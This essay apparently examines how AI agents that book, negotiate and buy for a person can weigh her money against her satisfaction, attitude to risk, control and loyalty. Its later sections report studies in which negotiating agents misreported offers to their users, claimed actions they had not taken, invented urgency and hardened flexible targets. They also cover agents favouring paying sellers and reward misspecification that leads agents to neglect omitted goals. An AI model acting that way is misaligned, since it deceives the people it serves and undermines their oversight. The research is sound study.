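Some results are more encouraging. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) had GPT-3.5 Turbo take part in conjoint studies, in which people choose between products with different features. The model reproduced known findings for existing features and, after further training, accurately predicted willingness to pay for new ones. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports that simulated customers can be valid for testing product ideas if researchers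 use a suitable method to obtain their ratings, and that these ratings vary with age and income much as real people's do.

These studies mostly concern groups of customers. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) comes closer to the agent's problem by estimating how much money people would accept to give up various digital and traditional goods. Detailed information about people, beyond demographics such as age and sex, made the estimates significantly more accurate, while rewording the instructions made little difference. Accuracy still varied between goods and between groups of people.

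The agent can therefore start from a language model's guess and correct it using the principal's own choices. Suppose that, by the model's guess, a point is three times as likely to be worth $200 to her as $20. The agent asks her to choose between A and C, and she picks A. With β at 1.2, that one answer lowers the probability that a point is worth $200 to her from 75 percent to 16 percent.

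## Satisfaction with the way the agent acts

Once an agent has an estimate of λ, it can decide how much of its principal's money to spend on a better room. But she may be unhappy even with a good room at a good price if she dislikes how the agent got it. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a fairly cautious client who finds out that her financial adviser made an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings and could have lost them all. The bet paid off, and she has slightly more money than safer investments would have earned her.

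Whether she lost anything of value depends on why she is cautious. On the instrumental view, her caution is only a strategy for getting money. She got the money, so she lost nothing. On the intrinsic view, she also dislikes having someone take risks with her savings, so she lost something even though the bet won.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the instrumental view in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that some people think a guarantee of something moderately good is a better way to get what they value than a chance of something very good. Two people can therefore value the same things equally and still choose differently.

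Clatterbuck and her co-authors object to the instrumental view with the example of two travellers, Pat and Matt, who hate waiting at airports equally and hate missing flights equally. Pat arrives three hours before her flight and Matt one hour before his. On the instrumental view, they differ only in strategy, but Pat seems to mind the wait less because it makes her trip less risky. That suggests risk affects how good the outcome is for her. She may find uncertainty distressing, or she may see herself as a careful person.

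The client has reason to be angry on either view, so her anger doesn't settle which is right. She has learned that her adviser gambles, and his next bet may lose. He may also have wronged her by acting without her informed consent, even if it cost her nothing. Neither reason would apply if she had given him full discretion and he retired the next day. If she still wished he hadn't made the bet, knowing that it won, then the risk itself mattered to her.

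### Whose attitude to risk to follow

Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) sets out three rules for someone who makes a risky choice for another person.

- **Permissive:** the agent may use any attitude to risk that a rational person could have, including its own.
- **Required:** the agent must use one particular attitude, whatever the principal's is. It might have to be neutral about risk, for example, or as cautious as a reasonable person could be.
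- **Deferential:** the agent should use the principal's own attitude, or its best guess if it doesn't know.

Clatterbuck and colleagues think the instrumental view fits the permissive or the required rule. If the client wants only money, any sensible strategy for making money serves her. The intrinsic view supports the deferential rule, because an adviser who ignores a downside for his client serves her badly even when he makes her money.

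Thoma largely agrees, but she points out that the instrumental view leaves some room for deference. Respecting a person's autonomy might include respecting how she pursues her goals as well as what they are. That depends on how much the attitude matters. If someone always takes the left-hand one of two identical lettuces out of habit, an agent doesn't wrong her by buying the right-hand one. Caution with savings may be more like a character trait or a resolution. Even so, a cautious person may be glad to have someone bolder act for her, so an agent that copies her caution isn't necessarily doing what she wants.

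The case for the permissive rule rests partly on responsibility. The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that decision-makers can reasonably be more cautious for others than for themselves, because they don't want terrible outcomes to happen while they are in charge. Thoma replies that if decision-makers may choose the attitude to risk, it is unclear why they may only be more cautious and never bolder. Bovens's argument hardly applies to a booking program, though its developers could make a similar one if they have to answer for its losses.

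Buchak combines two of the rules. If the agent knows the principal's attitude, it should defer to her, and otherwise it should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She argues that nobody could reasonably blame the agent for being too careful. Thoma notes that Buchak's original argument does not explain why the agent could be blamed for taking too much risk but not for taking too little. A saver who retires poor because her adviser kept everything in cash might well blame him. Thoma also cites Hecht's argument that taking a gamble can be permissible when it offers someone her only chance of a minimally decent life.

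In a conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that making a risky choice for one person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens across several people, because a gamble favours some of a person's possible futures at the expense of others. An agent that gives priority to the worst-off future will be cautious. But as Thoma observes of earlier versions of the argument, such an agent needs a further reason to take risks for a principal who is known to like them.

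The choices people make for others give little guidance. Thoma reports a meta-analysis by Polman and Wu (2020) in which people's predictions of what others would choose were relatively unrelated to what they chose for them. People were sometimes more cautious on another person's behalf and sometimes bolder. This is a problem for the view that deference is common sense, but people may often fail to do what they should.

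Deference is the natural rule for an agent acting for someone. Thoma thinks the case for deference may be stronger when the agent makes a choice the person would ordinarily make herself, perhaps with instructions from her. Nicholas Makins argues that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes, according to Philosophy & Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*.

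### Putting a number on caution

To follow a principal's attitude to risk, the agent needs a formula for it. Buchak's is risk-weighted expected utility (REU). List the possible outcomes from worst to best as o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting oᵢ or something better. Then

REU = u(o₁) + r(P₂)[u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)].

The sum starts with the worst outcome, which is the least she can get. It then adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability that she gets it and r is the risk function. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is less than p, she gives improvements less weight than their probabilities, which makes her cautious.

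Suppose the agent can bet on a fair coin, and its principal will win $200 or lose $100. To keep the example simple, count each dollar as one unit of utility. The expected value is half of $200 minus half of $100, or $50. If her risk function is r(p) = p², chosen here for illustration, the weight on winning is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and

REU = −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25.

A risk-neutral agent would take the bet for her, but she would refuse it. She values the bet as if the coin were flipped twice and she got the worse of the two results, so she would accept only if the prize were more than $300.

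Her caution here is different from the falling marginal utility of money. If her utility is given by the invented function V(w) = 20 ln w and she has $1,000, the bet raises her expected utility by about 0.8 points, so she should take it. She should refuse only if she has less than $200.

The agent could account for her refusal of the bet by making V curve more sharply, but λ is the slope of V, so this would also change how it books hotels. With the power functions that economists often use, a principal with $1,000 refuses the bet only if doubling her money would make each extra dollar worth about a thirtieth as much to her, compared with half as much under 20 ln w. An agent using the sharper curve would start booking hotel C for her as soon as she got a modest bonus.

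### One bet or many

Caution can also depend on how much the agent considers at once. Clatterbuck and her co-authors describe a client who is cautious both about each investment and about how much she will have at retirement. The two attitudes can conflict, as they do for the over-cautious savers mentioned earlier, so her adviser can't always defer to both.

For the same coin bet, with r(p) = p², the client values a package of two bets at −$12.50 and a package of three at about +$9. An agent that considers each bet separately will refuse all three, while one that considers them together will accept. Across a hundred bets, the chance of an overall loss is less than one in 2,000. Before the agent copies her caution, it needs to know whether she judges its work trade by trade or once a year.

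Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that an artificial agent's attitude to risk should depend on whom it acts for. If it acts for its user, it should share the user's attitude to risk or at least let the user set it. If it acts for a designer or regulator who controls many such agents, it should be neutral about risk in each choice, because that will almost certainly produce better results in total.

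When the money is personal savings, the total gain across clients can be misleading. If a company's agents make the coin bet once for each of a hundred clients, the clients will almost certainly gain as a group, with an expected total of about $5,000. But about half of them will lose $100, and the winners won't compensate them. A client with only one bet doesn't get the benefit of averaging that she would get from making a hundred bets with her own money. The argument for neutrality applies better when each person's gains and losses even out, or when everyone has agreed to share them.

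### Counting a dislike of risk only once

Decision theorists disagree about whether utility should include a dislike of risk. Thoma describes a patient who must choose between losing two years of life for certain and taking a 10 percent chance of losing 18. The average loss from the gamble is 1.8 years, but a cautious patient may still prefer the certain loss, even if she values every year equally.

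Ordinary expected utility theory can explain this with a curved utility function, in which losing 18 years is more than nine times as bad as losing two. But the function then combines how much she values the years with her fear of the gamble. If a booking agent used such a function, its satisfaction scores would combine how much she likes a room with how much she dislikes uncertainty.

Curving the function also can't explain some common choices. The economist Maurice Allais (1953) compared bets like these:

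| Bet | Chance of $5 million | Chance of $1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0 | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0 | 90% |

Most people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, but bet 4 to bet 3. In both comparisons, taking the riskier bet means giving up an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million. Under ordinary expected utility, the two exchanges have the same value, whatever the money is worth.

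A separate risk function can explain both choices. Suppose $1 million is worth 1 unit, $5 million is worth 2, and the risk function is r(p) = p². Bet 1 is then worth 1 and bet 2 about 0.99, while bet 3 is worth about 0.012 and bet 4 is worth 0.02. Defenders of ordinary expected utility can reply that these choices are mistakes, but a formula that fits them is useful to an agent that has to predict what its principal would choose.

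Others assign utility to the chances themselves. Thoma cites Stefánsson and Bradley (2019), who let a person value a 10 percent chance of losing 18 years separately from the loss itself. She also cites Weirich (2020), who lowers an act's utility to account for its riskiness. Both approaches fit the intrinsic view, on which the adviser's client had a reason to dislike the bet however it turned out.

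An agent can go wrong by using two of these methods together. Suppose the coin bet now pays $500 or loses $100. Its expected value is $200, but with r(p) = p² the principal's caution reduces its value to her by $150, to $50. She would still take the bet. If the developers also ask how much she would need to make up for an agent gambling with her money, she may well say $150. An agent that subtracts this from the $50 gets −$100 and refuses a bet she would have made herself.

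The two figures overlap because an agent normally estimates r from her choices, and any dread of losing has already influenced those choices. The agent can avoid the overlap by asking how she would feel if it made a bet she would have chosen herself. If she still objects, her complaint is probably about something other than risk, such as not having a say.

### The value of deciding for oneself

People may want control because they expect to choose better than someone else would. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people also value control for its own sake, which required separating control from its results. Participants could either run a project themselves or delegate it to another participant. Whoever was in charge chose the project and how much effort to put into it, and more effort made success more likely.

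Each participant named the lowest effort from the other person at which she would hand over control. At that level, someone who cares only about money should value the gambles from delegating and from keeping control equally. Participants later put a cash value on both gambles, this time with no control attached. They valued the gambles from delegation about 17 percent more on average, which means they had been giving up money to stay in charge. A large majority valued control beyond its practical benefits.

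The experiment gives a good reason to expect that control has some value, but not a figure that an agent can use. If its figure carried over to hotels, a principal who could find a room that left her $60 better off would hand over the booking only to an agent that could leave her about $70 better off. But the participants were giving control to a person whose interests partly conflicted with theirs, and they did not have to search through two hundred hotels. Many people would gladly pay to avoid that search.

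Economists call satisfaction with how something happens, rather than what happens, procedural utility. In *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2004), Frey, Benz and Stutzer argue that it comes from meeting people's needs for autonomy, competence and good relations with others. Part of their evidence is that self-employed people tend to be more satisfied with their work than employees, even when researchers account for pay and hours. People who like independence may choose self-employment, so the comparison can't show how much an average employee would gain from it. The job-offer study by Curhan and colleagues is also consistent with the idea of procedural utility.

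The agent can include procedural utility by adding a term M(m) for the manner, m, in which it acts:

U = S(x) + V(w − p) + M(m).

Suppose a point of satisfaction is worth $50 to the principal, and booking without asking leaves her 0.4 points less satisfied than being asked would, even counting the bother of answering. Hotel B then offers its $140 room for $130 to anyone who books within a minute. The $10 saving is worth only 0.2 points, so the agent should ask her first, even if the offer expires. At $110, the saving is worth 0.6 points, and the agent should book at once. These numbers are invented, but the agent can use the same method to weigh how it makes a purchase against the money it saves.

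This changes the earlier rule that a question isn't worth asking if no answer would change the booking. If she likes to decide for herself, asking may be worthwhile even when the agent is certain what she will say. It also means the agent shouldn't trade some limits against savings. If she has told it never to spend more than $100 without her approval, even a very good bargain doesn't entitle it to spend more without asking.

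### Agents that prepare a decision

An agent can keep the principal in control by preparing a decision and letting her change it. *An Automated Negotiation Agent for Permission Management* (Baarslag, Alan and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 66 university students and the private data on their own phones. An app offered the students money for access to their contacts, messages, photos, browsing history and list of apps. Each student made eight deals, worth up to £1 each, and expected the app to publish a sample of the data on a website.

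For half of the students, an agent negotiated first and set the permissions it expected them to want. The other half started with random settings. All the students could change the settings and ask for a new price, for 10 pence per request. None of them knew an agent was involved.

The agent's utility function was the reward minus a weight for each type of data shared. This is the hotel formula, except that the user receives money and gives up privacy. To find the weights, the researchers assumed that a deal someone accepted was at least as good for her as the deals she had rejected. People's choices were too inconsistent to satisfy all of these conditions, so the researchers picked the weights that violated them least. They calculated separate weights for three types of user, from the most to the least protective of their data, and the agent assigned each student a type based on what she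 had shared without regret.

After the first deal, students changed significantly fewer of the agent's settings than of the random ones. They were also more likely to agree that the agent's settings had been appropriate for them, with a median answer of 5 compared with 2 for the random settings. Yet with the agent's settings they earned no more money, regretted their choices about as often, and reported just as much work. They also asked for slightly more prices, 223 in total compared with 194.

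Baarslag and colleagues suggest that the students still checked everything because they didn't know an agent was working for them, and that people who came to trust it would leave more to it. The study can't confirm this. It also can't show whether people like having an agent decide for them, because the students thought they were looking at ordinary default settings. It does show that a better starting point can please people without earning them more or saving them effort.

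The researchers also worry that an accurate agent could leave people with fewer chances to change their minds. Baarslag and his co-authors call this risk the "padded room effect". Some students said that unexpected settings had made them try combinations they had not considered, and they didn't necessarily regret the result. In the hotel example, an agent that always proposes B may please its principal without her ever finding out that she would prefer C.

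### Agents that consult during a negotiation

*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studies how consulting the user during a negotiation affects agents built on language models. Its test, PRESENT, covers 11,200 runs of seven negotiation games with eight models. In some runs, the agent worked alone from a written description of its user's preferences. In others, it had to ask a simulated user about her preferences, could consult her at any time, and needed her consent to the final deal.

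| User's involvement | Change in payout compared with no user | Runs in which the agent misbehaved towards the user |
|---|---|---|
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% |
| Takes part only in the opening consultation | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Present but passive | −0.3% | 8.6% |

An agent working alone already had the user's preferences in its instructions, so the extra money can't come simply from learning what the user wanted. Users may have pressed for better terms than their written preferences suggested. Agents with an active user made smaller concessions in six of the seven games and, on average, opened with more aggressive offers.

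The gains were largest when the two sides were dividing money, at about 36 percent in a game about the price of one item and 26 percent in a game about splitting $100. There was no significant change in two games about sharing several kinds of goods, where both sides could gain from a clever trade. Only one side had a user in these runs, so some of the gain may disappear if both sides have one.

The misbehaviour was mostly misreporting, such as giving the user a wrong figure for the other side's offer or leaving out an important alternative. Agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't, or invented a reason to hurry. In one run, an agent urged its user to accept, claiming that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. In another, an agent told a passive user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the existing offer instead, and then blamed "the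 system".

An agent working alone has no user to mislead, so adding one was bound to increase this kind of misbehaviour. Comparing different users is more informative. Agents earned no extra money with a user who said only things like "I'll leave it to you", but still misbehaved towards that user in 8.6 percent of runs. Misbehaviour towards the other side also rose, from 2.6 to 5.5 percent of runs, when agents had an active user. Longer conversations explain about a third of that increase.

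Agents also turned flexible preferences into fixed demands in 17 percent of runs with an active user, compared with 3 percent without one. One user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but her agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". A principal who wants the agent to speak for her might object to this even if it gets her a better price. In these games, it had little effect on the price.

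The average also hides large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards its user in 50 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Terra in 1.6 percent. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the misbehaviour from the transcripts, so the exact rates depend on its judgement. Misbehaviour and payout were almost uncorrelated, so a developer who looks only at the money would miss the misbehaviour.

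Pan and colleagues measured payouts and behaviour, but not satisfaction, and GPT-5.6 Terra played all of the users. The results therefore don't show whether a real person would be happier with an agent that consults her. She might rate the agent highly because she enjoyed being involved and never learned that it had misled her. In PRESENT, users couldn't see the messages between the two agents. An agent that showed its user the other side's offers word for word would at least let her check what it told her about them.

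## Incentives when money is easier to measure than satisfaction

A principal can read the bill to check what her agent spent, but she can't easily check how hard it looked for a quiet room. If she rewards it for what she can check, it has a reason to neglect the rest. Economists first studied this problem in human workers, who want pay and dislike effort, and only part of their solution applies to software.

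### Paying a person to save money

The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a teacher who works on basic skills, which tests can measure, and on creative thinking, which they can't. A travel assistant is in a similar position. Suppose the principal hires a man who puts effort t₁ into finding lower prices and effort t₂ into comfort, for example by phoning hotels to ask which rooms face the street. The model then works as follows:

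1. His efforts bring her a benefit B(t₁, t₂), in dollars. (B and C stand for benefit and cost here, not for the hotels.)
2. They cost him C(t₁, t₂), the dollar value of his time and trouble. He takes some pleasure in the job, so he puts some effort into both tasks even without a bonus.
3. She sees his savings, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck, with an average of zero and a variance of σ₁². She has no measure of t₂.
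4. She pays him α₁x + β, where β is a fixed wage and α₁ is his bonus for each dollar of measured savings.
5. He dislikes uncertain pay. The uncertainty costs him ½rα₁²σ₁², where r measures how averse he is to risk.

The fixed wage only affects how the two of them share the gains, so the best bonus maximises B − C − ½rα₁²σ₁², given how he will respond to it.

The agent works on prices until a little more effort would cost him as much as the bonus pays. Comfort earns him no bonus, so he stops working on it as soon as more effort would cost him anything. Let B₁ and B₂ be the benefit to his client of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly extra effort on each task gets more costly as he does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. C₁₂ is positive if, for example, an hour of haggling leaves him too tired to read reviews.

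A larger bonus makes him work harder on prices, and each extra unit of that effort takes C₁₂/C₂₂ units away from comfort. The principal gains B₁ and loses B₂C₁₂/C₂₂. Weighing the difference against the cost of the effort and the risk gives the optimal bonus:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Suppose B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ₁² all equal 1. If the two tasks don't compete for his effort, C₁₂ is 0 and the best bonus is 50 cents for each dollar saved. The bonus is less than a dollar only because savings depend partly on luck. If C₁₂ rises to 0.5, the best bonus falls to about 29 cents. The table compares different bonuses with no bonus when C₁₂ is 0.5, assuming B₁, B₂ and the three cost rates stay constant.

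| Bonus per dollar saved | Effort on prices | Effort on comfort | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 | +0.10 |
| $0.50 | +0.67 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| $1.00 | +1.33 | −0.67 | −0.50 |

A principal who forgot about comfort would pay a bonus of 50 cents and lose more than half of the possible gain. Any bonus above about 57 cents would leave the principal worse off than paying no bonus.

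The best bonus also depends on her exchange rate, because B₂ is in dollars. Suppose a unit of effort on comfort adds 0.02 points of satisfaction. If a point is worth $50 to her, B₂ is 1, as in the table. If a point is worth $100, B₂ is 2 and the best bonus is zero. Above $100 the formula gives a negative bonus, so she should pay him less the more he saves. Work on one task may also help with the other. If he learns which rooms are quiet while haggling over the phone, C₁₂ could be −0.5, and the best bonus would be about 86 cents.

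Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage is best when the agent doesn't mind which task he works on and the principal gets nothing of value unless he puts some effort into the unmeasured one. This holds even if he doesn't mind risk at all. Any bonus for the measured task would draw all his effort to it, but with a fixed wage he does as much work as he is happy to do and divides it as the principal asks. They suggest that this is why home improvement contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and homeowners hate them. A builder could earn such a bonus by rushing details that the contract doesn't describe.

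The principal could also separate the tasks. In a version of the model with two workers, the best arrangement gives the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other, with stronger incentives for the first. She could pay one assistant a flat fee to choose the room, then pay another a share of any discount he negotiates on it. The second assistant can't save money by picking a worse room, though he may still give up breakfast in exchange for a lower price.

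Some evidence fits the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent representatives, where individual sales were hard to measure. They also note that managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit, while the owners of nearly identical franchises keep at least 90 percent of sales. These comparisons don't rule out other explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer one themselves for home improvements, where customers often change the design halfway through, making the deadline meaningless.

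### What changes when the agent is software

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker earns for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, describing them all costs too much, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Designers of reward functions have much the same difficulties. The paper concludes that errors in rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so designers should plan for them.

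The designers of a self-driving car face the same measurement problem, because they can easily reward it for arriving quickly but not for letting other drivers merge. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the reward for speed may therefore need to be weaker than it would otherwise be, and that designers should sometimes leave out an easily measured goal.

The rest of the model fits a booking program less well, because the program earns no wage, needs no compensation for risk, and has no private dislike of effort. Its goals compete for other reasons: its developers may limit how many pages it can read, and cheap rooms are often less comfortable. A smaller bonus also works differently. A person who gets one still has his pride in the job, but a program that only maximises savings will behave exactly the same if its developers multiply its reward by 0.29. They can change its behaviour only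 by changing the weight on savings relative to something else.

When an agent's forecasts understate differences in satisfaction, it can be right to give money less weight than the principal does. Suppose the forecasts pick up only half of the real differences between the invented hotels, so that the agent scores them 6, 7 and 7.5 instead of 6, 8 and 9. A principal who values a point at $40 should get hotel B, which costs $50 more than A but is two points better, a gain worth $80. The agent sees a gain of only one point, worth $40, and books A. Halving the weight on price corrects the mistake, but only because the forecasts shrink every difference by the same proportion. If they instead miss something specific, such as how noisy a hotel is, the agent needs information about that.

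Human workers also fill gaps in their contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an example from AI safety research in which a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and someone puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't include vases. A person whose contract didn't mention the vase would still walk around it, because he would expect to lose money or damage his reputation if he broke it, and he would feel bad about it. Similarly, a human assistant told to save money won't book a room whose door doesn't lock.

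Language models may be better at this than the robot. Riedl and Desai (2025) argue in *AI Agents and the Law* that training models to follow instructions also makes them better at inferring what a request leaves out. But they also mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. A model that can identify this price as too high may still buy the eggs if its instructions don't make it stop and check.

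Money poses a further problem because it is mostly a means to other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that should reach a final goal but also gets a small reward at a stage on the way. In its main example, reaching the final goal sends the agent back to a state where it earns nothing for a long time. The agent therefore earns the most reward by staying at the earlier stage forever.

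Something similar could happen to an agent that manages a travel budget. Suppose the principal values a point at $50, so the $140 for hotel B is worth 2.8 points to her. B offers 8 points, so the agent should book it if the alternative is no trip. But if the agent's reward includes the value of her bank balance every day, spending $140 lowers that reward by 2.8 points a day. After three days it has lost more than the 8 points it gained, so an agent that plans a month ahead never books anything. The developers should count the money once, as the value of what it can later buy.

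### Goals that the reward leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model how much damage an omitted goal can do. A person cares about L features of the world, but the agent's reward function includes only J of them. More of any feature is better for her, but limited resources prevent her from having more of everything. The agent changes the world step by step to raise its reward as far as possible.

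One example is a website that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Each of the four has a score. The true utility is the sum of the scores, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The reward includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose, using invented starting values, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two goals at 7 each, and that no score can fall below zero. Utility, the sum of the four scores, starts at 16. As the agent moves resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, when all four scores are 5. The agent keeps moving resources because its reward, which counts only revenue and engagement, is still rising. It ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others, so utility is about 14.1, lower than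 at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two general results. The first is that if the agent settles in a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level. This might be tolerable if that level isn't too bad. The second is that if an omitted feature can fall far enough, the agent will eventually push utility below any given level, no matter which features the reward includes.

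This second result holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good is compact. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or bad. This is true, for example, when the features contribute separately to the person's utility, each keeps using up at least some minimum amount, and each matters less and less to her, relative to what it uses up, as she gets more of it.

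A single hotel booking does not meet the theorem's worst conditions, because the agent chooses from rooms that already exist and one bad night does limited harm. An agent that negotiates a lease can do more harm. If its reward depends only on the rent, it may give up the deposit, the notice period and the right to repairs in exchange for small rent reductions, and the landlord has every reason to offer such trades. The early results may also look good, because an agent often starts by cutting waste, such as an extra the principal never used, and only later has to give up things she wants.

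Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider three remedies.

- The agent can leave every omitted feature as it found it. Gains in its reward are then real gains, if the reward values the remaining features correctly. The difficulty is that the agent has to protect a long list of features that nobody has written down. For a lease, a standard contract helps, because the agent can keep all of its terms and bargain only over the rent.
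- The person can revise the reward regularly, so that it always covers the features she currently cares about most, relative to what they use up. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for her to react.
- She can combine the two. If the agent trades only the feature that currently matters most against the one that matters least, and leaves the rest alone, repeated revisions lead to the best possible state.

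Without the assumption about waste, an agent might destroy a great deal of something the reward omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. The person could then be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching the agent off at once. The second and third remedies also require her to know what she cares about at each stage, and the evidence on unstable exchange rates gives some reason to doubt that she does. These remedies suit a principal who looks over her agent's last few bookings and says what has started to bother her.

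### Losses that principals don't notice

Such a review works only if the principal can tell when she has done badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (Troy et al., 2026) tested agents in a market where people exchanged real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each told a Claude model what they wanted to sell and buy, in interviews of less than ten minutes. Each then got a $100 budget and an agent to trade for them on the company's Slack. The agents couldn't consult anyone once trading began.

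The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants didn't know that there were two models or which market would count. The market that counted was one of the two with only Opus agents, who made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

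Opus got better results than Haiku in several ways:

| Comparison | Advantage of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so these differences matter. Opus sold one broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. The price estimates may exaggerate Opus's advantage a little, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

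Participants rated deals by Opus and Haiku almost the same for fairness, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. An average near 4 could also come from deals that were unfair in opposite directions, but the other questions gave similar results. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance.

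This doesn't prove that people can't tell the difference. With 28 participants, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. The satisfaction ratings are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage for Opus to an advantage of about 0.7 points on the seven-point scale. The participants were also volunteers from an AI company, trading with money the company provided, and they may have cared more about the fun of the experiment than about a few dollars.

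At an exchange rate of $50 per point of satisfaction, a loss of $2.50 is worth 0.05 points, which no questionnaire will reliably detect from a single deal. Over 200 purchases, these losses add up to $500. The principal may never notice them, although she would certainly notice losing $500 at once.

Ratings are therefore a poor way to detect overspending. They may reveal a disastrous purchase, but an agent that overspends slightly on every purchase can keep a good score. Ratings are even less reliable if the agent can influence them. A principal needs a check that doesn't depend on how she feels about the deal. She could compare a sample of purchases with prices elsewhere, or have a second agent negotiate for the same item without completing the purchase, much as agents did in Project Deal's parallel markets.

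Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents that arrange meetings and buy products. It scores how much value an agent obtains for its user and, separately, how carefully the agent worked. The second score is useful because a careless agent can be lucky. But a test of this kind has to assume what the user values, so it is most convincing where money is the main thing at stake.

Prices can't replace ratings either. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. That purchase could have passed a check against market prices.

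### Commissions and the duty of loyalty

Suppose now that hotels pay the agent a commission of 15 percent, so that it earns $13.50 for hotel A, $21 for B and $36 for C. If the principal values a point at $50, an agent that books C instead of B earns an extra $15 and leaves her $50 worse off.

She could offset the commission by paying the agent 15 cents for every dollar it saves, so that it earns the same whichever room it books. But a flat fee and a ban on commissions achieve this more simply, and the offset fails if some hotels secretly pay more than others.

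Riedl and Desai describe a user who asks an agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs the agent has an arrangement with that seller. The user may be satisfied, since the price is within her limit and she never learns of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, which requires agents to act for the principal's benefit in everything they do for her. In another of their examples, a principal sends an agent to buy goods for $10,000. If the agent finds them for $9,000, he may not charge her $10,000 and keep the difference.

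The duty doesn't require an agent to buy whatever is cheapest. Riedl and Desai also imagine a principal who allows up to $100 to deliver a document by ten the next morning. The agent could use the postal service for $75, but he pays a courier $95 because he thinks the post has become unreliable. Like the disloyal shopping agent, who spent an extra $25, he spent $20 more than he had to, but he did it to serve the principal's purpose. The principal or an auditor can't tell the two cases apart from a log of prices alone. They also need to know what alternatives the agent found and whether anyone paid the agent to prefer one.

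Courts can't enforce the duty against software in the usual way. A human agent who spends $150 when the limit was $100 may have to pay the extra $50 himself, but a program has no money to lose. The law would have to act against people or companies instead, and it may not be obvious which ones. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts a human agent, who owes loyalty to one principal, with an AI agent, whose behaviour depends on the user and on the companies that train, host and develop it. If a booking agent favours one hotel chain, the cause could be a commission, a line in the developer's instructions or an accident of training.

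*Governing AI Agents* (2025) discusses placing AI agents under a general duty of loyalty, and suggests that developers could also train them to be uncertain about what their principals want. An uncertain agent is more likely to ask, which helps when it has misunderstood its principal. Uncertainty helps less when a commission rewards a different choice, because an agent can know exactly what its principal wants and still have a reason to choose something else.

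### Testing whether agents are loyal

Agents can also fail their principals without earning anything from it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight language models in negotiations over things like refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each agent had a limit it must not cross, a range of offers it could accept only with its principal's approval, and private facts it should not reveal. The other side followed fixed rules, so every model faced the same opponent.

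Liu counts a negotiation as faithful if the agent reaches the right outcome without going beyond the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing secrets. The best model was faithful in 75 percent of cases and the worst in 6 percent. A simple program with fixed rules reached 92 percent, though Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the test worked. Models that made more deals were generally also faithful more often, but 48 percent of all agreements involved at least one breach.

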